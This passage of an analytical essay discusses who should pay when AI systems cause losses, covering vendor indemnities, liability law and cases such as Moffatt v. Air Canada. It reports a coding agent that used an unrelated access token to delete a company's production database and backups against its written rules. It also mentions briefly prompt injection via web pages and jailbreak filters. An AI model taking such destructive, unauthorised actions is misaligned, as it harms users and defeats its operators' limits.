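Moral hazard matters only if the user has a precaution worth taking. Some AI tasks leave users several, while others leave them almost none.

| Task | What the user can do | Likely value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding agent working on a company's database | Keep backups and limit what the agent can delete | High, at low cost |
| Legal research | Look up every case the AI cites | High, though it takes time |
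| Shopping agent | Set a spending limit and read expensive orders | High for large purchases, low for small ones |
| Translation into a language the user can't read | Hire a translator | High, but removes most of the saving from using AI |
| Browsing agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page | Limit its access to accounts and files | Limits the damage, but the user can't see the attack coming |
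| Any product with a faulty new update | Stop using it once something goes wrong | Low for the first losses |

Full cover does little harm in the last case, since users could hardly have prevented the loss. It is riskier for legal research, where a lawyer can discover an invented precedent by looking it up. But a refund wouldn't restore the lawyer's reputation, so even a fully covered lawyer has a reason to check.

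Fewer checks should also be worth doing as AI improves. If the tax agent became ten times more reliable, reading the return would cut the chance of a mistake from 0.2% to 0.1%. The check would save $1 and still cost $5, so skipping it would be sensible. De Chiara and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their model, where making the developer liable is always better once a system is accurate enough that nobody needs to check it.

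Backups will probably remain worthwhile for longer, because they cost little compared with the losses they prevent. In the deleted-database example, the vendor could promise every customer $4,000, the amount a customer with backups would lose. Customers would keep their full incentive to make backups, and the vendor would bear the whole loss that backups can't prevent. The vendor wouldn't have to prove that anyone had been careless, but it would need a fair estimate of what a careful customer loses.

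## Which firm in the AI supply chain can prevent a loss

The deleted-database example involved one vendor and one customer. In practice, a coding agent usually depends on a model developer, a deployer that builds the agent on the developer's model, a cloud provider that holds the data, and a customer that gives the agent access. Any of them could be the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the loss most cheaply. When an agent did delete a company's database in April 2026, the cloud provider and the customer seem to have been the ones who could have taken the cheapest precautions, although most headlines blamed the AI.

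### What each party can see and change

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an agent asked to resolve a customer's complaint. The employee who asks wants only a draft reply, but the employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the agent's maker has set it to send messages without confirmation. If a message it sends reveals private information, the employer and the maker both contributed to the leak, even though the employee's request was harmless.

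For a coding agent, control divides roughly like this:

| Party | Can see | Can change | Learns from failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | How its model behaves across many products | The model's training and testing | Patterns across products, if somebody reports them |
| Deployer | The agent's steps and the customer's instructions | Approval steps, blocked actions, choice of model | Patterns across its own customers |
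| Cloud provider | Which commands arrive and what data they affect | What each access token allows, delays, backups | Deletions by people as well as by agents |
| Customer | What the data is worth and who depends on it | The agent's access, separate backups | Only its own accidents |

The model developer can do the most about a recurring fault, such as a model's tendency to delete things when it gets stuck, because one fix could help every product that uses the model. But the developer may never hear about most accidents, since customers complain to the deployer or the cloud provider. Only the customer knows that its database is worth $2 million, but the customer has usually had no earlier accident to learn from.

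### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, it lost its production database, the live one its customers relied on, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Its founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

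A Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the production database and its recent backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway required no confirmation.

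PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. Crane says Railway never warned that the same token could delete data. PocketOS had also given the agent explicit safety rules, and Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

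Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that Railway later restored the data from off-site disaster backups. Crane's earlier statement that three months of reservations were gone was too pessimistic, though there was still disruption that weekend.

Crane's account is also one side of a dispute, though it quotes Railway's chief executive as replying that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", which suggests that Railway accepted at least part of the criticism. The agent's written "confession", which listed the rules it had broken, is weaker evidence because a model asked to explain a mistake can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about details that came from the chatbot.

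PocketOS and the rental companies bore the losses from the disruption, mostly in staff time. Railway did the recovery work. Crane had contacted lawyers, but these accounts contain no mention of compensation from Railway, Cursor or Anthropic.

### What would have prevented it

Several precautions were available before the accident. Their costs are guesses based on the kind of work each would take.

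| Party | Precaution | Likely cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Train and test the model to stop and ask before irreversible actions | High, but it would protect users of many products |
| Cursor | Require a person's approval for destructive actions, enforced by software outside the model | Moderate: engineering work and interruptions for users |
| Railway | Limit each token to one purpose, and confirm or delay deletions | Low per customer, though some customers' automated scripts would need changes |
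| Railway | Keep backups apart from the data and promise a recovery time | Moderate: storage and staff |
| PocketOS | Keep a recent copy with another provider, and keep tokens where the agent can't find them | Low: storage and a few hours' work |
| Rental companies | Save a copy of the next day's bookings | Low, but they had little reason to expect the loss |

Railway looks like the least-cost avoider of the deletion itself. A single change to its system would protect all its customers from agents, careless employees and thieves with a stolen token. Crane says Railway's users had been asking for tokens with more limited permissions for years.

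PocketOS could not change Railway's system, but it could have prevented most of the damage by keeping a separate copy of its data. It had good reason to do so, because some of its customers could not operate without its software. Crane complains that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, which defeats much of their purpose, but Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

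Since Railway had the data all along, a faster recovery might have prevented much of the harm too. Crane wants cloud providers to publish how quickly they will restore lost data. How much a promise of faster recovery would have cost Railway depends on how hard the off-site backups were to retrieve.

This comparison covers only one accident. A more cautious model would also prevent accidents at cloud providers with worse safeguards than Railway's, so Anthropic's more expensive precaution could still be worth taking.

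If Cursor had guaranteed its customers against deletions by its agent, it would have compensated PocketOS and had more reason to enforce approvals. Cursor could not have redesigned Railway's tokens, but it could have refused to cover customers whose cloud provider allowed deletions without confirmation. Railway might then have changed its system to avoid losing those customers. Calabresi and Melamed had this kind of bargaining in mind when they suggested placing a loss on whoever can most cheaply bargain with the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the loss at the lowest cost.

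### Air Canada's chatbot

Responsibility was much easier to settle in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But according to a page the chatbot linked to, the airline did not accept claims after travel.

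Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that should have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare. The tribunal awarded the C$650.88 difference plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

Air Canada was the least-cost avoider. It set the fare policy, ran the website, and could compare the chatbot's answers with the policy. Customers could have prevented the loss only by checking one part of the site against another, and the tribunal saw no reason they should have to. The airline also learned from the mistake. In February 2023 an employee admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

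The decision protects customers less than a loss guarantee would, however. Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have owed nothing for the same wrong answer. Air Canada argued that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline.

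No chatbot supplier took part in the case, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. If a supplier had caused the error, the airline would still have had to pay Moffatt and then claim the money back from the supplier. Few companies would pay lawyers to recover C$650.88. A small loss may therefore stay with the deployer even when the contract would let it recover the money.

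### Dividing a loss among several firms

If several firms should each take precautions, giving each a share of the loss can motivate them. Britain does this with scam refunds, which the firms that send and receive the payment split equally. But an equal split isn't always best.

As with the shopping agent's safeguard, a firm that bears a share *s* of the losses will take a precaution only if *s* is greater than *c*/*b*, where *c* is the precaution's cost and *b* is the losses it prevents. The firms' shares add up to 1. A split can therefore motivate every firm to take its precaution only if their values of *c*/*b* add up to less than 1.

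Suppose a coding agent's mistakes cost customers $1 million a year, and the model developer, the deployer and the cloud provider can each prevent a different $300,000 of those losses.

| Firm | Precaution | Yearly cost | Smallest share of losses that makes it worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | More training on irreversible actions | $150,000 | 50% |
| Deployer | Approval before deletions | $60,000 | 20% |
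| Cloud provider | Delay before deletions take effect | $30,000 | 10% |

All three precautions are worth their cost. The minimum shares add up to 80%, so a split of 60%, 25% and 15% would give every firm a reason to take its precaution. If the firms split the loss equally, the developer would save only $100,000 by spending $150,000, so it would not take its precaution. If the developer's precaution cost $240,000 instead, the minimum shares would add up to 110%, and no split would work.

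In this example, the developer should bear the largest share even though its precaution is the most expensive. The least-cost-avoider principle would put the loss on the cloud provider, on the assumption that any one of the firms could prevent the same accidents. If a delay by the cloud provider prevented all the losses that the other two could prevent, it would be wasteful for them to act as well, and the cloud provider should bear the whole loss.

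The PocketOS accident is closer to that second situation, since either a more limited token or an enforced approval step would probably have stopped the deletion. But the precautions overlap only partly in the accidents they prevent. For example, Railway's safeguards don't protect data on a customer's own computers.

A contract could also assign responsibility according to what went wrong. *Delegation Rights* proposes making an agent's provider responsible when the agent exceeds its permissions. Such a rule can be hard to write. In the PocketOS incident, as Brinsa points out, the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. Cursor, as the provider, would pay if "permissions" means the written rules, but PocketOS would bear the loss if it means the access.

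Making a firm bear a large share of a loss also does little good if the firm can't afford the precaution. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* raises this as a risk of making developers liable.

### How a refund could reach the model developer

A deployer that refunds a user may have *recourse*, a right to recover some of the money from another firm. Its contract with the model developer might include an indemnity or a warranty that covers the loss. If the law makes both firms liable for the same harm, the one that pays can often claim a contribution from the other.

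A deployer that makes a voluntary refund is less certain to recover the money from the developer, because the developer can argue that the deployer did not owe the refund. A deployer that plans to offer a loss guarantee therefore needs to agree on recourse with the developer beforehand.

Even then, a liability cap can remove most of the effect. Suppose a fault in the model costs a deployer $1 million a year in refunds. The developer could spend $120,000 a year on extra testing that would reduce the refunds to $400,000.

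| Deployer's recourse against the developer | Developer's yearly cost without the testing | Developer's yearly cost with it | Does the testing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $120,000 | No |
| Capped at $100,000 | $100,000 | $220,000 | No |
| Capped at $500,000 | $500,000 | $520,000 | No |
| Full | $1,000,000 | $520,000 | Yes |

With the $100,000 cap, the testing saves the developer nothing because the remaining refunds still exceed the cap. Even the $500,000 cap isn't enough, although the developer would be paying half the loss.

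The deployer could offer to pay for the testing, since it would spend $120,000 to save $600,000. That might work for one large deployer. If the refunds were spread across 1,000 small deployers, each would save only $600 and would rather let the others pay.

The guarantee might still affect the developer through competition. Unlike most individual users, a deployer that pays for every failure has claims records and a strong reason to use them when it chooses a model. If another model causes fewer refunds, the deployer can switch, and the developer loses sales even though its contract protects it from claims. This pressure is weak if rival models fail about as often or if switching is expensive.

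It is even harder for a deployer to recover what it pays out when the firm that could have prevented the loss isn't its supplier. If Cursor had compensated PocketOS, it might have had no contract with Railway to claim under. It could perhaps have taken over PocketOS's claim against Railway, as insurers often do after paying a customer. But it would have been bound by any liability cap that PocketOS had accepted, much as the banks in the Schnucks case had to accept the card network's limits.

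The firms would also need evidence of what went wrong. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, expects businesses that use agents to need records of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits the business enforced. If the deployer has already compensated the user, the firms can argue over those records without making the user wait.

### What European law requires

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for some losses regardless of their contracts. It applies to products that firms place on the market from 9 December 2026. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product and counts the providers of AI systems as manufacturers. They must pay without proof of fault if a defect in their product injures a person, damages the person's property or destroys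 data that the person doesn't use for work.

A manufacturer can't exclude or limit this liability to the injured person by contract. If several firms are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The firms can still agree how to divide the cost among themselves, subject to national law. So a cap on a model developer's liability in its contract with a deployer wouldn't reduce the injured person's compensation, but it could leave the deployer paying for the developer's mistake.

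A deployer may also be liable in its own right. According to Hennis, a company that substantially changes someone else's product, without the original manufacturer controlling the change, is treated as a manufacturer once it supplies the changed product or puts it into use. That gives a deployer a reason to test its changes to a model.

The directive covers few of the losses that AI guarantees might address. If a defective AI assistant erased someone's family photographs, the owner could claim. PocketOS could not claim for its data, because it used the data for work. Moffatt could not have claimed either, since the loss was an overpriced ticket rather than an injury, damaged property or lost data. In Hennis's example, a sales team asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records, and the agent merges two that aren't duplicates, so a customer's history disappears. The directive wouldn't cover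 that loss either, so contracts would largely determine who pays.

### American officials on who should pay

American officials have recently insisted that companies can't blame their AI agents, but they haven't settled which company should pay. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, objected to the idea that agents "break loose" and have wills of their own.

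FTC Chairman Ferguson said that when AI companies had reported losing control of a system, records later showed that the system had followed instructions. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes his conclusion: "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

PocketOS is a difficult case for that comparison. By Crane's account, nobody asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions told it not to take destructive actions without a request. It is also unclear which company was in the position of the person holding the hammer, since PocketOS gave the agent its task, Cursor designed how it worked, and Anthropic trained the model. Even if we reject the excuse that the agent acted alone, we still have to decide which company was responsible.

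Ferguson's earlier decisions suggest that he would not automatically choose the model developer. In September 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake consumer reviews. Brinsa reports that he thought a provider was liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the product to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. But on the day of his dissent, Ferguson also backed a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. A vendor that exaggerates its agent's safeguards could therefore be more likely to face an FTC case than one whose agent makes a mistake.

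His remarks are not law, but the agency is acting on its concerns. By early October it had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI safety, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Ferguson argued in the Rytr case that the agency can punish a practice as unfair only if it causes substantial and unavoidable injury, which could be hard to show for a company that kept no backups of its own.

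Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as telling Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent seemed to want the maker of an AI tool held liable, whereas Ferguson's comparison points to its user. Both men prefer existing law to new rules.

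Existing law may leave some victims with no one to sue. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent breaks into a system without being told to. Weil, who favours a large role for liability, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This gap matters most to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

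Several proposals would fill it, mainly by making model developers pay.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers | Failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills |
| Trahan's draft bill | Developers | Harm, even if they took reasonable care |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Developers, and in some cases deployers | Harm from defective designs, missing warnings and broken warranties, among other things |
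| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, without proof of a defect |

The Senate Judiciary Committee says the AI LEAD Act would give AI companies an incentive to design safer systems. The Act would make deployers liable for misusing a system or modifying it without authorisation. But a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This condition would help victims get paid, but a solvent developer may not be the firm that could have prevented the loss more cheaply.

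Holding only developers liable makes more sense for catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would exempt deployers and users from liability, and would not let a developer argue that its model "acted on its own". If a model could help someone start a pandemic, the company that trained it could do more to prevent that than any shop or airline using it. For a deleted database, the same rule could put the loss on Anthropic while Railway, which could have taken a cheaper precaution, paid nothing.

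## What AI vendors' indemnities cover today

The largest AI vendors promise to defend business customers who are sued because the AI's output copied protected work, such as a publisher's article, and to pay any damages. No law requires them to do this. They promise very little if the AI gives a wrong answer, loses data or injures someone, and in some of those cases the customer has to pay the vendor's costs.

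### Copyright claims

Microsoft announced its copyright indemnity on 7 September 2023. IBM followed three weeks later and Google in October, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI's Copyright Shield Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI Created Content*. By the end of the year, OpenAI, Adobe and Shutterstock were offering similar protection, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Durner, in *Anthropic Indemnification*, quotes Anthropic's promise to do the same from January 2024 for businesses that use its models. Because so many rivals offer much the same indemnity, customers can no longer use it to tell which vendor has the safer product.

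The table draws on Microsoft's licensing terms, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the service terms of AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and Google Cloud's published list of covered services. Google's exclusions come from Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, and Anthropic's come from JD Supra's account of the terms Anthropic introduced.

| Vendor | Who gets the indemnity | Main conditions | Some of the exclusions |
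| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Business customers of its paid Copilot assistants and of Azure OpenAI | Leave the safety systems on, have the rights to the input, and apply extra safeguards to configurable products | Trademark claims; uses that the customer should know are likely to infringe |
| OpenAI | Businesses that build on its models; ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers | Use the filters and citation features, and have the rights to the input | Trademark claims; modified output; beta services |
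| Amazon | Users of listed services, mostly its own models and tools | Turn on the filters, follow instructions and keep records | Trademark claims; infringement that the customer's own fine-tuning caused |
| Google | Users of listed services | Pay for the service, without credits or a free tier | Trademark claims; use after the rights holder has complained |
| Anthropic | Business customers | Keep to the permitted uses | Some claims over the customer's prompts; wilful misconduct |

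These indemnities can be worth far more than the customer paid for the product. AWS sets no cap on what it will pay. OpenAI exempts its indemnity from the liability cap in its May 2025 business contract and promises not to weaken the indemnity materially without the customer's written agreement. In *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*, Microsoft executives Smith and Nowbar promised that the company would pay any judgment or settlement, and named no limit. Google Cloud says Google covers claims over how it trained its models as well as what they produce.

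The exclusions can still take away much of that value. OpenAI won't pay if the customer modified the output or combined it with products that OpenAI didn't provide. But a deployer that builds an app on OpenAI's model nearly always combines the output with its own product, so the combination exclusion, read literally, could remove most of what OpenAI promises to deployers. A court might apply it only where the combination caused the infringement, but OpenAI's service terms contain no such limit. AWS does state a limit for fine-tuning, which it excludes only if the infringement would not have happened without it.

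A customer also has to know which company is giving the indemnity. AWS sells access to other developers' models through its Bedrock service, but its list of covered services names Amazon's own models, and AWS treats the others as third-party content with separate terms. A company that uses Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock therefore has to rely on Anthropic for indemnity against copyright claims.

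Putting most copyright losses on vendors makes sense. A customer who gets a paragraph from a chatbot can't easily tell that it closely follows a novel they have never read. The developer chose the training data and can build a filter that compares the output with protected works, so the developer is probably the least-cost avoider.

The exclusions mostly concern things that customers can check more easily than vendors can, such as whether they had the right to upload a document. In an example from TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained*, a customer asks Copilot for an original logo and gets one that resembles an existing trademark. Microsoft would not cover a trademark claim over the logo. The customer can search a trademark register before using it, and only the customer knows what the logo will be used to sell.

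### Wrong answers, lost data and injuries

Suppose a company pays OpenAI $60,000 a year and has a $500,000 loss. Under OpenAI's service terms of November 2026 and its business contract of May 2025, what OpenAI would cover depends on the kind of loss.

| What happens | What OpenAI owes the company |
| --- | --- |
| The AI's marketing copy repeats a protected article, and the publisher sues the company | The full $500,000, if no exclusion applies |
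| The AI miscalculates a price, and the company sells at a loss | Probably nothing, because OpenAI doesn't promise accuracy |
| The service doesn't work as its documentation describes, and staff have to redo the work | At most $60,000 |
| One of OpenAI's agents pays the wrong supplier | Probably nothing, because users are responsible for their agents' transactions |
| A chatbot that the company built on OpenAI's model gives dangerous advice, and the injured person sues OpenAI | Nothing, and the company has to cover OpenAI's damages and legal costs |

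OpenAI's cap doesn't apply if OpenAI was grossly negligent, but gross negligence is hard to prove. In the last row, the deployer instead indemnifies the model developer for claims related to the deployer's application, and the cap doesn't limit what the deployer might owe. If a fault in the model caused the dangerous advice, the developer could pass the loss to the deployer, which cannot retrain the model.

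AWS accepts even less responsibility for lost data. Its June 2026 customer agreement makes customers responsible for their own backups and excludes any liability for the value of their content (AWS, 2026). Under these terms, the customer in the deleted-database example couldn't recover any of the database's value, not even the $20,000 that the cap allowed.

In August 2026 AWS added DevOps Agent and Security Agent to the services its indemnity covers, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to online contracts. The terms of the indemnity didn't change. AWS would defend a customer if DevOps Agent wrote code that infringed somebody's copyright, but the ordinary cap and exclusions would apply if the agent took down the customer's website.

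Vendors have been quickly adding terms about AI agents, mainly to make customers responsible for the agents. OpenAI's terms on agents date from 30 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Users must set suitable limits for their agents, review what they do and take any payment errors to the bank or payment provider. If the bank treats the payment as authorised, the user may get no refund. Customers who use AWS's payment tool for agents, which is still in preview, are solely responsible for transactions and disputes. ConductAtlas reports that Google Cloud extended its ban on high-risk activities to AI agents in October 2026.

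Microsoft makes customers solely responsible for any agent they build with its AI services. Since August 2026, the same has largely been true of agents that Microsoft's own consultants build. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) explains that Microsoft still promises that its consultants will work professionally but gives no warranty on the code, designs or agents they deliver, even when the customer has paid for them. A separate contract can change this.

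Microsoft asks customers to indemnify it for physical injuries. It says its online services are not designed for uses in which a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. If a customer uses them that way and somebody sues, the customer must pay Microsoft's damages and legal costs, without a cap, even if the claim is that Microsoft designed the service negligently.

There is a reasonable argument for part of this term, because Microsoft can't know that an ambulance service has started using its chatbot to sort emergency calls, while the ambulance service can keep a human dispatcher. But the term also protects Microsoft when it could have prevented the injury more cheaply than the customer. The injured person can still sue Microsoft, so the term has less effect on whether the victim is compensated than on who finally pays. If the ambulance service couldn't afford the indemnity, Microsoft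 would still bear the loss.

Vendors seem more willing to accept liability for things they fully control. According to SAMexpert, in June 2026 Microsoft accepted the same liability for mishandling the web searches that customers' agents make through Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, as for mishandling other customer data. But whether an answer is wrong often depends on the question, the customer's data and what the customer does next, which may explain why vendors cover copyright and little else. In copyright cases, they may also prefer to run the defence themselves, since a customer that lost could set a bad precedent for them.

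### What ordinary AI vendors promise

Most AI vendors are much smaller than these companies, and many don't offer even the copyright indemnity. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published by Stanford's law school in 2025, compares AI vendors' terms with those of ordinary online software, using data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. Only 33% of the AI vendors indemnified customers against third parties' intellectual property claims. Mack calls this a sharp contrast with ordinary software vendors but doesn't give their figure.

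| Term in the vendor's contract | AI vendors | Ordinary online software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack thanks TermScout for access to data on thousands of technology contracts but doesn't say how many came from AI vendors or how TermScout chose them. If there were only 50 AI contracts and they were a random sample, the true share with a documentation warranty would probably be between 7% and 27%, still well below 42%. But the true share with a liability cap would probably be between about 79% and 97%, so AI vendors might be no more likely than other software companies to cap their liability. Neither range accounts for a biased sample. For instance, vendors that have their contracts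 certified may offer better terms than those that don't.

It is also unclear whether the 33% covers claims over the AI's output or only claims over the software itself. These are separate promises, and OpenAI makes both. IPsoft expressly excludes claims over output and tells customers to check the output themselves.

The documentation warranty promises only that the service will work as its documentation describes. OpenAI gives one, which makes it more generous than most AI vendors on Mack's figures. But its contract expressly declines to guarantee that output will be accurate, so a chatbot that invents a court case may still be working as documented.

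In *Indemnifying for AI Output*, the law firm Fenwick tells AI start-ups that corporate customers increasingly want indemnities for output, and that some drafts combine copyright claims with claims over defamatory or harmful content. It advises start-ups to treat these as separate risks and to tie any cap to the fees the customer pays. It warns that a broad, uncapped indemnity could make it harder to get insurance or attract investors.

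That is sensible advice for a company that one large claim could bankrupt, but a buyer might mistake an indemnity capped at about a year's fees for full protection.

### Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment

Microsoft's indemnity, the Customer Copyright Commitment, is the closest existing model for a guarantee that also requires safeguards. To be covered, a customer must meet all of its conditions. The customer must not have disabled or evaded the safety systems while producing the disputed output, must have had sufficient rights to the input, and must not have used the output in a way that the customer knew or should have known was likely to infringe. The claim can't be about a trademark. Customers using products with configurable safety settings must also apply the safeguards on a separate list.

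That list, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, matters most to deployers. A business that uses an ordinary Copilot has nothing extra to do, because it can't change the product's safety systems. A business that builds a writing and coding assistant on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, must do all of the following.

| Safeguard | What the deployer has to do |
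| --- | --- |
| Standing instruction to the model (a "metaprompt") | Include an instruction to avoid copyright infringement |
| Testing | Test the product for copied material, deal with any significant continuing copying, and keep the report |
| Filter for protected text | Set it to block matches |
| Filter for protected code | Set it to block matches, or to label them and then comply with any licence it cites |
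| Filter against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round the model's restrictions) | Set it to block them |

The filters a deployer needs depend on what its product does. A product that only generates images or transcribes speech needs the standing instruction and the testing, but none of the filters. The only rule for GitHub's coding tools is that customers must either block code that matches public code or comply with the licences the tool cites.

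Some deployers make their product feel faster by showing users text before Microsoft's filter has finished checking it. Since May 2024, Microsoft's indemnity has not covered this text if the filter later flags it as protected. The indemnity now mainly covers copying that the filter misses, and Microsoft is the party that can improve the filter.

A deployer that asks Microsoft to defend it must show that it met every requirement. A deployer that tested its product carefully but lost the report could therefore lose the indemnity. Under Regulation E, by contrast, the burden of proof is on the bank.

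Microsoft reworded parts of the commitment in 2026 without clearly changing who qualifies. In June it deleted a sentence that named Copilot Studio as a covered product. SAMexpert found that Microsoft had not announced the deletion, but that Copilot Studio still appeared to qualify because it remained on the list of safeguards. If a customer connects an outside model to Copilot Studio, that model's output is covered only if the model runs in Azure OpenAI and the customer applies that service's safeguards.

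In August Microsoft rewrote the condition about configurable products in its AI terms. The old version named Azure OpenAI and any other covered product with configurable safety settings. The new version applies to every covered product with those settings, without naming Azure OpenAI. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) calls the edit a minor update for clarity, and a comparison of the two versions supports that description.

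The more important risk is that Microsoft can change the list of safeguards without changing the main contract. SAMexpert points out that the list applies even to customers who keep the default settings. Microsoft generally gives customers six months to adopt a new safeguard for existing products, but safeguards for a new product or feature can apply from launch. A deployer that met every condition in January could therefore lose its cover by December without changing anything.

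### Whether customers can meet the conditions

Berry (2025), an analyst who advises Microsoft's business customers, argued in *Trust but Verify Your Data in Microsoft's AI Services* that most customers will probably never be able to use the protection. Berry thought meeting the conditions would probably require extra services, spending and staff training.

Berry's forecast seems too pessimistic for ordinary Copilot users, who have no extra safeguards to apply. The conditions on safety systems and input also concern the particular output in dispute, so one employee's misuse of Copilot shouldn't end the company's protection for everything else. The forecast is more plausible for deployers, especially small ones that have never written a formal test report.

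The condition about input is difficult for everyone to apply. *Why Microsoft's Copilot Copyright Commitment may not mean much for customers (yet)* (Foley, 2023) reports that in September 2023 the analyst Michael Cherry compared it to a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for Microsoft. He argued that people often don't know whether they may use a piece of content, particularly when the answer depends on an exception such as fair use. If an employee pastes a competitor's brochure into Copilot and asks for something similar, deciding whether the company had "sufficient rights" to the brochure could be almost as hard as deciding the copyright claim itself.

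Cherry expected most customers to feel reassured anyway, and to assume they could use Copilot as much as they wanted. If that is right, the indemnity could make some customers less careful without protecting them, because the carelessness that led to a claim would also disqualify them from the indemnity.

### Who has a reason to prevent copying

An indemnity that covers only customers who use the vendor's safeguards can give them a stronger reason to use those safeguards. Suppose each copyright claim costs a business customer $200,000, and 20 in every 1,000 customers face a claim each year without the safeguards, but only five do with them. The safeguards alone would save a customer an average of $3,000 a year. If the vendor also indemnifies customers who use them, the average saving rises to $4,000, because the customer no longer pays for the remaining claims. A customer who could apply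 the safeguards for $3,500 a year would do so with the indemnity but not without it.

The effect on the vendor depends on how many customers qualify. Suppose the vendor could halve every customer's risk by spending $400,000 a year to train its model on licensed material.

| Customers who meet the conditions | Claims per year | Total losses | Vendor pays | Vendor's saving from licensed material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
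| 200 | 17 | $3.4 million | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 600 | 11 | $2.2 million | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | $1 million | $1 million | $500,000 |

The vendor would buy the licensed material only if nearly all customers qualified. If only 200 qualified, the material would prevent $1.7 million of losses but save the vendor $100,000. Strict conditions can therefore leave fewer customers covered and give the vendor less reason to improve the model.

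Helping more customers qualify would reduce claims but raise the vendor's indemnity costs. When all 1,000 customers meet the conditions, there are 12 fewer claims than when 200 do, but the vendor pays five times as much. Considering the indemnity alone, the vendor would be better off if customers failed to meet the conditions. But it also wants to sell its product, and Microsoft makes some of the conditions easier to meet. It gives deployers a sample instruction to copy, and it sets the safety settings itself in its ordinary Copilots so that users can't get them wrong.

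As with the American chip card rule, a deployer that turns on the filters Microsoft names gains little under the indemnity by adding a better filter of its own. But the testing requirement is broader, since a deployer must deal with any significant copying it finds continuing. Microsoft can also update its list as it learns which safeguards work.

Smith and Nowbar gave the filters already in Microsoft's Copilots as one of three reasons for offering the indemnity, so the history of the commitment gives little support to the idea that it caused Microsoft to add filters. The filters presumably made the promise cheaper to keep. Smith and Nowbar also predicted that requiring customers to use the filters would create "incentives for everyone to better respect copyright concerns".

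A vendor that has since improved its filters or licensed more training data may not have done so because of its indemnity. Copyright owners also sue developers directly. Foley notes that by September 2023 Microsoft was facing a class action over GitHub Copilot, and authors had sued OpenAI and Meta over training data. Such lawsuits would give a developer a reason to license its training data even if it offered its customers no indemnity. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare developers that faced similar lawsuits but offered different indemnities.

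The indemnity clauses of Microsoft, OpenAI and AWS don't require them to publish how many claims they receive, pay or refuse. Even if the vendors published these figures, a low number of paid claims would be hard to interpret, because the filters might work well, copyright owners might prefer to sue the developers, or customers might be failing the conditions. If vendors published how many claims they refused and which condition each customer had failed, buyers could at least see how often the cover applies.

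## Guarantees against an AI system's own mistakes

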